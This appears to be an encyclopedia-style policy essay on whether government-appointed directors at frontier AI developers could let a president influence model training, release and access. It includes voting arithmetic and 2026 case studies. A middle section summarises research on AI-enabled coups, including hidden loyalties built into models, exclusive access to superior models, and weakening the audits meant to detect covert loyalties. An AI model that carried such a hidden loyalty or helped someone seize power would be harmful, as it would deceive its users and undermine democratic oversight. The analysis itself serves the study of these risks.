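# Government-appointed directors as a channel for executive control over AI developers

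## State-appointed directors and the proposals for AI companies

A government-appointed director, or public director, is a voting member of a company's board chosen by a public authority. Governments have long appointed directors to the boards of railways, banks and utilities. In 2026 some American politicians proposed doing the same at frontier AI developers, the companies that train models among the most capable in the world. Supporters want the public to have a vote in these companies' decisions. Critics fear that a president or prime minister who controls the appointees could influence how the companies train their models, when they release them and who may use them. Without public directors, a few founders and investors keep that power, which is also a risk.

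### What a board does

A company's board hires and dismisses the chief executive, approves strategy and the largest commitments, and oversees risk. It acts by vote, usually a majority of the directors present, so a single director cannot order an engineer to change a model. Each director can read the board's papers, speak before a decision, and cast one vote.

Nvidia, which designs the chips that many AI developers train on, gave an unusually visible example in November 2026 of a president seeking to influence a board's decision about who would run a company. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*, the board accepted chief executive Jensen Huang's resignation on 11 November, amid reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. On 17 November the chairman said the directors did not intend to bring him back, but on 22 November they voted unanimously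 to do so. The board had also formed a committee of independent directors to oversee national-security and export risks. Although the federal government owned no stake in Nvidia, President Donald Trump claimed credit for Huang's return. ABC News' *'I made the deal'* (2026) reports that he told CNBC, "I convinced them. I made the deal."

Directors' main fiduciary duties in American law are care and loyalty. Care requires them to inform themselves and deliberate before a vote, and loyalty requires them to act for the company and its shareholders rather than for themselves or a sponsor. Unless the law creating the seat provides otherwise, a government-appointed director owes the same duties as the other directors, so an instruction from the White House would not excuse a vote that harms the company.

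The duties leave directors a lot of room, though. Under the business judgment rule, courts in Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, generally won't second-guess directors' informed decisions if they acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company materially affects. A public director at either company could vote to delay a dangerous model and defend the vote as part of the job, but a director with a political motive could offer the same defence.

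### Four routes to a seat

The most direct way to establish a government-appointed director is by statute, which can specify who appoints the director, for how long, and who may remove them. For example, the US president nominates most of the directors of Amtrak, the national passenger railway, and the Senate confirms them.

A golden share is a special share that gives a government specified rights, such as a veto or a board seat, without requiring a large investment. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* notes that the federal government obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025, with a veto over some corporate decisions. Depending on its terms, a golden share may carry a board seat or only a narrower power, such as blocking a factory closure.

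Ordinary equity comes with votes, but the voting rules affect how many directors a shareholder can elect. Where shareholders fill each seat by simple vote, a holder of 51% can choose the whole board, so a government with 5% could not be sure of choosing anyone. Some companies instead use cumulative voting, which lets shareholders put all their votes behind one candidate. To be certain of *k* seats out of *n*, a holder then needs more than *k*/(*n* + 1) of the votes, which is more than 10% for one seat on a board of nine. With 5%, a government could guarantee itself a seat only on a board of twenty or more. Otherwise it would need a contract or the help of other shareholders.

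Under the structures in place in late 2025, buying shares in OpenAI or Anthropic would not by itself give the buyer control of the board. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the operating company's board, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can choose a majority of the company's directors.

The last route is approval, in which the company proposes candidates and a public authority accepts or refuses them. The Defense Department uses this arrangement for outside directors at some foreign-owned defence contractors. The company still formally chooses the directors, but an official who can keep refusing candidates may end up with much the same influence as one who appoints them.

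### Where the proposals stand at the end of 2026

No leading US developer appears to have a state-appointed director. The talks so far have mostly concerned money, and a company started them. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been privately pitching a government stake to officials for months before the idea became public. In April 2026 Altman outlined a public wealth fund through which citizens would share in AI's gains. On 5 June Trump said the government might take stakes in the largest AI companies, and he described this as making Americans partners "in this revolution".

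In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government a 5% stake. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* cites a person familiar with the matter who called the conversations very preliminary. OpenAI wanted other developers to contribute similar stakes, perhaps through investment accounts for American households. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic called the idea a "political move" to win the administration's favour. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) gives a valuation of $1.25 trillion for November, at which a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion.

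Trump has left open the option of the government taking stakes in frontier AI developers. In a TIME interview published on 1 October, he ruled out nationalising them. When the interviewers asked why the government did not take shares in them, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic and the administration had both denied discussing a stake in the company. In late November, Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) still cited the July discussions about OpenAI and mentioned no agreement.

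A deal modeled on Intel's would not give the government a director, because its roughly 10% stake in the chipmaker came without board representation, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. CoinGape is a cryptocurrency news site and a weak source for this. Any new stake would in any case need its own terms. IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) lists voting rights and the choice of who oversees the investment among the matters still to be settled in a possible purchase of Nvidia shares.

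Proposals for government board seats have come from the left. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would take half the stock of the largest AI companies for a public fund and give the fund representation on their boards. Abdul El-Sayed also proposed public board seats in his 2026 U.S. Senate campaign in Michigan.

Axios expects that a deal with the AI developers would require an act of Congress, but that may be a weaker barrier than it sounds. According to CBS News, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has counted 41 companies in which the federal government has acquired stakes during Trump's second term. Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at Cato, says the administration acquired them without congressional approval. He also expects the Congress that Democrats will control from January 2027 to investigate the stakes.

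Foreign money has reached AI developers sooner than money from the US government. Nairametrics reports that investors from the United Arab Emirates joined OpenAI's latest funding round and that the Saudi company Humain put $3 billion into Elon Musk's xAI. It mentions no board seat in either case.

### The case for public directors

A developer that decides how much testing is enough, or which requests its model should refuse, sets a level of risk for people who own none of its shares, may never use its products, and cannot avoid the risk by switching to another company. The companies themselves warn that continued development could end in human extinction, even if the chance is small. If they are even roughly right, democracies would normally reserve such decisions for people whom voters can remove.

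At present, a few executives make the decisions about AI's risks and benefits. Altman has said that the world should accept some bad outcomes in return for the technology's benefits. Austin (2026) replies in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, "Nobody elected Altman to make that choice." Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the founders' good intentions have been a poor substitute for a vote. Both OpenAI and Anthropic began with people who feared what unrestrained corporate development would do, they write, but both companies yielded to the market incentives they had set out to resist. If that account is right, there is reason to doubt that better founders would solve the problem. The board would need a director whose seat does not depend on investors.

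An outside regulator, the obvious alternative to a state-appointed director, often learns of a decision after the company has made it and relies on what the company reports. A director reads the papers beforehand, can question the chief executive, and has a vote on whether to keep him. The United States also has little outside regulation of AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building a joint standards body with no federal overseer. It is modelled on FINRA, the self-regulator of the American brokerage industry, but Austin objects that FINRA works only because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it.

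This is a serious argument, and polls suggest that many Americans share the worry behind it. Austin cites one in which 57% favoured immediate federal regulation, and another in which 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. However, people can support such rules without supporting public directors. Austin also criticises officials as much as executives. Austin's standard for legitimate governance includes transparency, which a public director would struggle to provide because directors must keep most board business confidential.

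Schneier and Sanders want full public ownership of the companies, but only if the markets reject them. OpenAI has had to cut its fundraising target from at least $30 billion to between $15 billion and $20 billion, but investors value it at $1.25 trillion, so they have not rejected it.

None of this resolves the basic complaint that people bear the risk of decisions in which they have no vote. A public seat would resolve it only if the director holding it represented those people, which would depend a good deal on who appointed the director.

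### The state, the executive and the incumbent

"The government" can mean the state, the executive or the incumbent, and a director may serve one of these at the expense of the others. The state is the legal order, including the legislature, courts and ministries, that continues when an election removes the people in charge. The executive is the president or prime minister and the officials they can dismiss. The incumbent is the person who holds the top office now, with a career to protect and perhaps an election to win.

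Huang's return to Nvidia shows that a president and his cabinet secretaries can disagree. The German Marshall Fund's *Governance of One, Accountability for None* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio had both voiced concerns, which went unheeded. Trump reportedly dialled into the board meeting, and later agreed that stock prices had "probably" motivated him. The board, however, said that input from senior officials had satisfied it that Huang posed no national-security risk. A public director instructed to represent the government would have had to choose between the president and two of his cabinet secretaries, while Congress prepared hearings.

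Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* points out that a government that owned part of OpenAI would have a financial reason to let it release a model, and calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. That conflict of interest could distort a safety decision under any president. An incumbent who wants a company's help to stay in office presents a different, political danger, and a rule that addresses the Treasury's financial conflict might do nothing to prevent it.

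### A test for political ends

Political ends are aims that help the people now in office to keep or extend their power, as distinct from public purposes that any government could defend openly. Motives are hard to prove and officials often have several at once, so it is more practical to examine the act:

- Is it public? Outsiders should be able to learn what happened, who decided it and why.
- Is it general? The same rule should cover everyone in the same position.
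- Is it open to review? A court, a legislature or an independent inspector should be able to examine the act and reverse it.
- Would its defenders accept it from their opponents in office?

People already reason in the last of these ways. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser in the White House, has cautioned against government stakes in AI companies, partly, Axios reports, because of what they could mean with Democrats in power. A partisan may refuse anything from the other side, or say yes without meaning it, so the question works best as a check on answers to the other three. Publicity also needs some exceptions. A company should not publish an unrepaired security flaw, but it can disclose that it delayed a product and who voted for the delay.

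In a hypothetical case, a developer's tests show that its new model can break into the control systems of water utilities. The public director proposes a sixty-day delay so that the utilities can repair them, and the board agrees. The company announces the delay and outlines the reason. Competitors whose models reach the same score must wait too, and a court can hear a challenge. Most supporters of the government could accept the same delay from the opposition, so it passes that test. But if a competitor friendly to the president releases an equally dangerous model the same week, the delay no longer applies to everyone, and the cyber risk starts to look like a pretext.

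Suppose the public director persuades the company to cut off a small firm that runs voter outreach for the main opposition party, on the stated ground that the firm breached the terms of use. The governing party's supplier has done the same thing but keeps its access, so the cut-off fails on generality. It also fails on review, because the firm has nowhere to appeal. The governing party would be very unlikely to tolerate the same treatment after losing an election. Political work should not exempt a firm from the rules, however, so the cut-off could pass if the firm had used stolen voter data and the developer applied its ban to both parties with a right of appeal.

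In the third, harder case, the developer has a model well ahead of anything on sale, and the public director arranges for only the president's staff to use it. No one loses existing access, and governments have good reasons to see powerful models early, such as testing them for threats to national security. But the president's staff also plan legislation, handle the press and think about the next election. A model that helps with all of that strengthens one office against Congress, the courts and the opposition, who may not know that it exists. Few of the president's supporters would want the next president from the other party to have it on those terms. The arrangement could be repaired by publishing the contract, limiting use to listed tasks such as defending federal networks, letting congressional auditors read the logs, and giving Congress and the courts access to the same model for their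 own work, which would end the staff's exclusive access.

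## How a board seat could influence training, release and access

In the last of those cases, the president's staff had a powerful model to themselves because a public director had arranged it. No director could do that alone. Other people would have to agree, go along with it or fail to notice. The argument that public directors could become a channel for executive control therefore has five premises:

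1. The director acts on the executive's wishes.
2. The director's powers reach the decision.
3. The company's staff carry the decision out.
4. Nobody stops it.
5. The result gives the incumbent a lasting advantage.

Directors can act on the executive's wishes only if they know what those wishes are and have a reason to follow them. A director who wants another term can often guess what would please the president without being given an order. Fiduciary duty allows directors to act on that guess as long as doing so doesn't harm the company. How often appointees behave this way is an empirical question, and the other premises matter only if some appointees do.

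A director can influence a decision if it comes before the board or a committee, or if the person who makes it depends on the board for a job, a budget or a bonus. Staff then have to carry out the decision. They might do so because they agree with it, mistake the work for a routine task, or expect to lose their jobs if they refuse.

Other directors, the people who choose them, judges, members of Congress and journalists could all obstruct an attempt to use the board seat for executive control. To do so, they would have to find out about the attempt, have some power to act, and use that power before the damage was beyond repair.

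A lasting advantage is probably the hardest condition to meet. The president would need something from the company that opponents could not get from another developer, and the advantage would have to outlast the next election. A new president would normally inherit the power to appoint public directors, so the incumbent would have to turn a temporary lead into one that voters, courts and legislatures could no longer reverse.

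Since the full conclusion needs all five premises, it is less likely than any one of them. If each premise had a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones held, the chance of all five holding would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The 70% figure is only illustrative, and one success can make the next more likely. For example, a director who helps to install a compliant chief executive also makes it easier to get staff to cooperate. Harm can also occur without all five premises holding. An opposition party that loses its software supplier a month before an election suffers even if the president gains nothing permanent.

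### A director's powers and a developer's decisions

A government-appointed director could influence six kinds of decision at an AI developer. The company writes rules for how its models should behave, such as what they refuse and how they discuss politicians, and trains the models to follow them. It sets training priorities by deciding which skills get staff and computing power. It chooses release dates and which customers may use a model. It may give a government special access, for example to a model that nobody else can use yet. It may also make exceptions to its own safety policy, perhaps by releasing a model before testing is finished.

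Access to information is the power a director can use without anyone else's vote. Delaware law lets directors examine a company's books and records for purposes reasonably related to their position. At an AI developer, board papers might show what an unreleased model can do, when the company plans to release it, and where managers want an exception to the safety policy. A government-appointed director who passed this to the White House without permission would usually breach a duty of confidentiality. But officials who knew a release date could time a request to arrive the week before. They can also make such requests without a board seat. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) reports that, according to a CNN source, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners.

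The chair normally sets the agenda with the chief executive, but any director can request an item or ask a question. A director could use this to influence the written rules for model behaviour, which the board might otherwise never discuss. Suppose a public director asks for a quarterly report on whether the company's model treats the president's policies fairly. Managers would then have to answer for this every three months, and the team that drafts the rules may soften the model's answers about the president's record so that the next report has fewer problems to list. This could happen without a board vote, and the minutes would show only a question about fairness. A published report covering politicians of all parties would be much easier to defend.

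Committees do much of a board's detailed work, so a seat on the right one can give a director more influence than a vote on the full board. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's safety and risk committee had two members when the company filed for its stock-market listing in October 2026: Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House. Liddell is not a public director, and his old job is no evidence that he acts for the president. If a public director became the third member of a committee like this, that director would settle every vote on which the other two disagreed. Such a committee would naturally handle doubts about a release date or requests for an exception to the safety policy.

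A public director could also exert less obvious influence through the compensation and nominating committees. The compensation committee sets the targets that determine the chief executive's bonus, and a target for government revenue would shift training priorities towards what federal agencies want to buy, even if the board never discussed training. The nominating committee proposes new directors. The Standard reports that Anthropic has put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee, under an exemption from the usual Nasdaq rule that its members be independent of management. A public director on the committee could help choose new directors and so gain allies without the government appointing anyone else.

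Board votes matter most for decisions that managers cannot make alone, such as the annual budget, the largest computing contracts and perhaps a major agreement with a government. The budget affects training priorities, though only broadly, and a government agreement could give officials special access. The board will almost never consider an individual customer's account, but it might consider a general policy on customers. For example, directors could vote to bar "organisations under foreign influence" and leave managers to decide which campaign groups the phrase covers.

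The power to hire and dismiss the chief executive gives influence over all six decisions, because the chief executive can make or change most of them without a vote. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has this power only indirectly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that, under the powers the prospectus describes, the trust can remove the directors it elects but cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. A president who could appoint and remove most of a company's directors would have similar influence. He could not dismiss the chief executive himself, but he could keep replacing directors until the board did.

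A board's decision to dismiss a chief executive doesn't always last. OpenAI's previous board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO* describes the company as still strengthening its governance in 2026 after that episode. The threat of dismissal may be more useful to a public director than dismissal itself. If three members of a nine-person board already oppose the chief executive, two more votes would be enough for dismissal, so the chief executive has good reason to listen when those three ask for a later release.

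### How much a vote is worth

A simple model can estimate how often public directors would change the outcome of a vote. The board has nine members, a motion needs five votes to pass, and each member other than the public directors independently votes yes or no with equal probability.

On a nine-member board, a single public director decides the outcome only when the other eight split four against four. Those eight can vote in 2⁸ = 256 ways, and 70 of these (27%) are even splits.

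On a nine-member board where three public directors always vote together, the other six can vote in 64 ways. If none or one of the six votes yes, the motion fails even with the bloc's support, and if five or six do, it passes without it. The bloc decides the outcome when two (15 ways), three (20 ways) or four (15 ways) of the six vote yes, which is 50 of the 64 cases, or 78%. Five public directors would be a majority and could pass a motion on their own.

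| Public directors voting together | Ways the others can vote | Ways in which the bloc decides | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 70 | 27% |
| 2 | 128 | 70 | 55% |
| 3 | 64 | 50 | 78% |
| 4 | 32 | 30 | 94% |
| 5 | 16 | 16 | 100% |

Three directors who vote as a bloc are a minority of the board, but they decide nearly three times as many votes as a single director. Rules that keep public directors below a majority may therefore leave them with more power than their number of seats suggests, if they vote together.

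Directors usually approve what management proposes, and a chair who expects a close vote will often postpone it, so the even odds are the least realistic part of the nine-member example. If each of the other members instead has a 90% probability of supporting management's proposal, a single public director is decisive in less than 0.5% of votes and a bloc of three in about 11%. Public directors in the minority would then have to get most of their influence from information, committee work and private persuasion.

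Directors may also owe their seats to the same few people. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its listing, a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes for the directors whom the trust does not choose. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* adds that each continuing founder gets one vote on how to use that holding, so if a simple majority decides, four people can fill all of those seats. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Three public directors on a board like this would face organised groups, and might have influence only when those groups disagreed.

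Other directors may defer to a public director because they want federal contracts or fear an investigation, and they may take the public director's opinion as a hint of what the White House will do next. If two of them always follow the public director's vote, that director effectively has three votes.

Low attendance can also let a small bloc of directors decide a vote. Under Delaware's default rule, a board can act when a majority of its members attend, and a majority of those present decides. If only five of nine directors join an emergency call, three voting together can pass a decision.

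### What AI could add to an incumbent's power

Even full control of a board would give a president only what the company's models could do for him. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how much that could be once AI systems outperform people at a wide range of work. Davidson is a senior research fellow at Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy. Filan (2025) interviewed him about the paper in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, starting with how people stage coups without AI. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers to obey, officials to keep the state running, and other people in authority to stand aside, and any of them may refuse. Davidson and his co-authors argue that advanced AI could remove much of this protection in three ways.

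Exclusive access is the danger that a board seat could most easily create. A few officials or company leaders could have sole use of AI that surpasses human experts at strategy, persuasion, weapons design or cyberattacks, and use it to build up their power until they could take over. For example, a government-appointed director could propose a contract giving the president's staff early access to a model. The board would approve it as valuable business, and engineers would set up the service as they would for any large customer, all without anyone having to break a rule. Turning that access into lasting power would be harder. A few months' use of a better model gives the incumbent a lasting advantage only if the model is far ahead of its competitors and the president's staff can use it to weaken the courts, Congress or the opposition before others catch up.

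Another is a hidden loyalty, a disposition built into a model to favour one person or group without its users or most of its developers knowing. The paper's example is military robots that pass their security tests and later take part in a coup. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish this from a general political slant, which ordinary tests can detect fairly easily. They judged that current models lacked the awareness, intelligence and independence to pursue someone's interests covertly across many situations, but might soon acquire them. They also found that the defences, from protecting training systems to monitoring models in use, were all significantly underdeveloped.

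A public director would struggle to create a hidden loyalty in a model. The board could hardly vote for one, and a director with no technical role would need skilled employees to do the work and deceive their colleagues. The director could more easily weaken the people who look for hidden loyalties, by voting to cut the audit budget or supporting an exception to the testing policy. Government help may not make up for this. Banerjee and Aarne want intelligence agencies to test developers' security and the Department of Homeland Security to run a centre for sharing warnings. These measures make sense against a foreign state or a rogue employee, but much less if the model is loyal to the president, who directs the agencies and the department.

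Lastly, AI could replace the people who might refuse to cooperate. Davidson and his co-authors are thinking mainly of soldiers and civil servants, whom a leader could replace with AI systems loyal to him alone. The same could happen inside an AI developer. thezvi reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to "close the loop", meaning that AI systems would improve their successors, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. A developer that needs fewer researchers also has fewer people who could object to a change in training. The AI systems that replace them could object instead, if their written rules tell them to refuse to help anyone seize power. Davidson and his co-authors recommend such rules, which would make control of the rules more valuable to a president who wanted to remove them.

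The paper is about the future, and nobody has yet staged a coup in any of these ways. Its conclusions depend on AI becoming much better than people at the relevant work, and on one group gaining a lead that others can't quickly close. If several developers remain similarly capable and sell to everyone, exclusive access gives much less of an advantage.

The paper's arguments can be used both for and against public directors. Its warnings apply to the heads of AI companies as well as to heads of state, and its recommendations include more government oversight of developers, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing the strongest systems among several institutions. A public director who insisted on the audits would reduce the risk that a founder builds a model loyal to him or her, but one who answers to the president might vote against the audits to protect the president's interests.

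### Whether boards decide technical matters

Sceptics can reply that most of these decisions never reach a board. Directors meet a few times a year, many have no technical training, and they would not understand a change in training data if they saw one. Anthropic's safety policy seems to support this view. Conservative Free Press' *Trillion-Dollar Gamble on AI Doom*, a weak source, says the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval to the company's risk reports, which then go to the board and the trust. On this account, the directors see the reports but do not approve them. The trust is even less involved, since it does not manage daily operations, according to Financial Express.

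This is a good objection to the idea that a public director could dictate a line in a model's written rules or choose its training examples, but it works less well for larger decisions. Directors with no technical training can understand a decision about whether to sign a government contract or hold back a model for two months, and such decisions involve enough money to interest them. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, wants investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. A president's demand would also test that authority, and a chief executive who holds it still answers to the board.

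Boards could also take on more technical decisions in future. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers what would happen if the US government brought the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work, into a single project under its control. She takes no position on whether it should. In her design, Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts the legal power to decide whether the project could train a large model at a new level of computing power or use finished models for particular kinds of research.

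The project's technical teams would have to come to the board before the main training run, after it, before anyone used the model internally, and before the model gained access to further systems or data. Each time, they would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe, and they could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. This board would routinely decide technical matters, so the sceptics' objection would no longer apply to it.

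Suppose the voting example instead required a supermajority of six votes out of nine, with the other six members again voting independently at even odds. Three public directors who want the project to continue would get their way in 42 of 64 cases, or 66%, compared with 57 of 64, or 89%, under a simple majority. If they want it to stop, it continues only if all six other members vote for it, which happens in one case in 64. A supermajority rule therefore makes it harder for a president's appointees to push through a dangerous step, but it also lets them block a safe one very easily.

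### Internal checks in a centralised project

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent risk could halt a training run through a designated contact. A longer pause would need approval from more senior people, and the board would make the final decision. The president could also order an immediate halt. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that someone might use a safety concern as cover for sabotage, and offers an alternative in which staff request a pause and reviewers answer quickly.

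The project would have two more oversight teams. An internal audit team, perhaps under a special inspector general with the power to demand records, would check whether people followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. Separate risk monitors would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint but would not decide whether to go ahead, because people who want a project to continue may talk themselves into a lower estimate.

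These checks address accidents. Hastings-Woodhouse does not cover the danger of concentrated power, though she thinks it deserves serious consideration. Some of the checks would still help against political misuse. She would limit the board as far as possible to questions of technical safety and leave strategic uses of AI to other parts of the government. Under that rule, arranging a private model for the president's staff would fall outside the public directors' role. But the executive could still arrange it some other way, and she concedes that no clear line separates safety from strategy.

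Unlike a pause in a single national project, which would stop everyone, a pause at one of several private developers would help its competitors. A president could therefore favour a friendly company by having his appointees find safety problems at another. The decision would look prudent in the board's minutes. Detecting the bias would require comparing tests and decisions across companies, which an audit team inside one of them could not do.

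### Whether employees and other directors would refuse or leak

Employees are a stronger obstacle at an AI developer than at most companies because few people can replace them. OpenAI's staff defeated their own board in 2023, but in a public fight over a chief executive they wanted back. A quiet request might not provoke similar resistance. The engineer who sets up a separate service for a government office may see an ordinary contract, and the person who suspends a campaign group's account may see an ordinary breach of the terms of use. To refuse, employees must see the political purpose, and the people who plan the work can divide it so that few do.

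A leak takes fewer people than a staff revolt. One employee with the right document can alert a journalist or a member of Congress, and this becomes more likely as a plan involves more staff. Leaks are a serious risk for anyone trying to build a hidden loyalty into a model, since the work could involve several specialists and would cause a scandal if it came out. An exclusive access arrangement is less likely to leak because the company can call the contract confidential for national security reasons, and an employee who revealed classified details could go to prison.

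The law gives such an employee limited protection. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the federal rules for contractors' employees cover reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", a phrase that fits an unsafe model better than a political favour. She also describes a proposal that would protect anyone who reasonably believed that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely, but a worker who saw the company help the president's campaign might not qualify for that protection either.

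Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes a formal channel for dissent, modelled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency that licenses American reactors. Three people, ideally from outside the dissenter's chain of command, would hear the complaint and have to resolve it. The dissenter would stay anonymous, could speak through a representative, and could appeal. She acknowledges that fear of retaliation has often kept people from using channels like this. To handle complaints about political misuse, the panel would also need members whom neither the public directors nor the chief executive could dismiss.

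Other directors are better placed than employees to notice when a government-appointed director asks for something improper. They read the same board papers, can ask why only one office gets the new model, and can have their dissent recorded in the minutes. At Anthropic, they could also warn the Long-Term Benefit Trust. An obviously improper request is therefore risky for the director who makes it.

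If the president's office offered a large, profitable contract for six months of exclusive access, the other directors could approve it because it was good for the company, even if they had no loyalty to him. Shareholders would have made money, so they would have little loss to sue over. At a public benefit corporation, a director could object that the board's duty to the people the company affects extends to citizens, and that the deal would give their president a private advantage over Congress and the courts. Those citizens could not sue to enforce that duty themselves, because Delaware allows only shareholders with a large enough holding to do so.

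## What a board seat adds to the executive's existing powers

A president who wants to influence an AI developer may not need a director on its board. In 2026 the US government persuaded OpenAI to postpone one model, imposed controls that led Anthropic to switch off two others, and began approving who could use some of the most capable systems, all without having appointed anyone to either company's board. If the executive can already do this, a seat might add little to its power, and the argument against public directors would be much weaker.

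### Model releases and access in 2026

OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 in late June because the government asked it to. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly warned Sam Altman not to release the model without approval. The United States had no general law requiring such approval, and Tom's Hardware mentions no other legal basis for the warning. Officials had raised safety issues, but OpenAI thought the intervention was out of proportion to them. Claims Journal reports that OpenAI still made significant changes before releasing the model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI changed the model itself, the government influenced more than the release date.

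In Anthropic's case, the government used a formal legal power. In June it applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the first time it had used such controls on an AI model rather than on hardware. The controls blocked foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic disabled both worldwide for most of the month. Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so blocking users abroad would not have been enough. A company that doesn't know its users' citizenship may have to block everyone.

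Export controls on commercial technology normally rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act lets the Commerce Department require a licence, sometimes by writing to a single company, and exempts most of these decisions from the usual court review of agency action. Officials had worried about what Anthropic's Mythos models could do in a cyberattack. Anthropic and OpenAI both called the government's response excessive. Anthropic restored access around the start of July.

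A third intervention concerned developers' choice of customers. Anthropic had been choosing which organisations could use its Mythos cybersecurity model through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, relays a CNBC report from July that both partner lists now needed government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House described participation as voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disputed this. A voluntary programme needs no statute, and a company that objects has no order to challenge in court.

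All three interventions have reasonable security grounds, and none is clear evidence of political ends. Anthropic's quarrels with the administration raise suspicion about the export controls, but simple favouritism is a less likely explanation because OpenAI received similar treatment within weeks, while it was courting the administration with talk of a government stake.

The interventions do less well at applying one standard to all developers. Executives complained that the government was acting case by case, and Claims Journal reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an independent regulator under the Securities and Exchange Commission. In July the plan was with the White House chief of staff, and Trump had not yet reviewed it. Without a common standard, outsiders can't easily tell whether officials delayed a model because of its test results or because of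 who built it.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or to control weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lawsuit alleges Trump strong-armed Intel*. The Pentagon maintained that it should be able to use the models for any lawful purpose. In early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products.

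The designation relied on two statutes, one for defence purchases and one for federal purchases generally. Both let officials exclude a supplier whose products an adversary might use for spying or sabotage. Anthropic was an American company in a dispute over contract terms, so this was an unusual use of the power. The company sued in two courts, arguing that the government was punishing it for its views.

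The courts initially reached different results. In March a federal judge in San Francisco blocked Trump's directive and the designation under the defence statute while the case continued. In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the other statute before hearing the case in full. In August, Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*, still described Anthropic as facing a Pentagon blacklist. By then the company had hired Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, to manage its relations with the government.

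This dispute shows a limit of outside pressure. The government could stop buying Claude and frighten other customers who wanted federal work, but it could not rewrite Anthropic's terms of use. A government-appointed director could have tried to change those terms from inside the company. The director would have known before the Pentagon did how firmly management intended to refuse, and whether any other directors thought the refusal was a mistake. If the other directors had been evenly divided, the appointee's vote could have settled the matter, and the company would have announced the new terms as its own decision.

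### The Intel stake

The government's stake in Intel is the best-documented case of the executive gaining influence over a technology company without appointing a director. Intel had won up to $7.8 billion in grants for factories under the CHIPS Act of 2022, and about $3.2 billion more for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for defence and intelligence agencies. It had received about $2.2 billion when the administration withheld the rest in 2025 and said it was renegotiating the terms.

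On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, over his investments in Chinese companies. Tan met Trump at the White House four days later. Trump said afterwards that he had told Tan at the meeting that the United States should have 10% of Intel, and that Tan had agreed to consider it. Hindustan Times' *Inside Intel's Tricky Dance With Trump* presents the stake as something Intel gave in exchange for the president's support.

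David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, made Intel the offer on 18 August. WIRED published Intel's internal notes of the negotiations in November 2026, in a report by Noah Shachtman. Griffing's *Trump Accused of 'Socialism' Following Bombshell Report Revealing Intel Threat* quotes Shapiro's warning, recorded in the notes, against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but said that refusal would have consequences he could not predict. Attack of the Fanboy's summary of the same report adds that he told Intel to consider the benefits of having a friend in the administration who could help it with matters such as finding customers. The directors thought the economic terms unattractive, according to their minutes, but approved the deal on 22 August.

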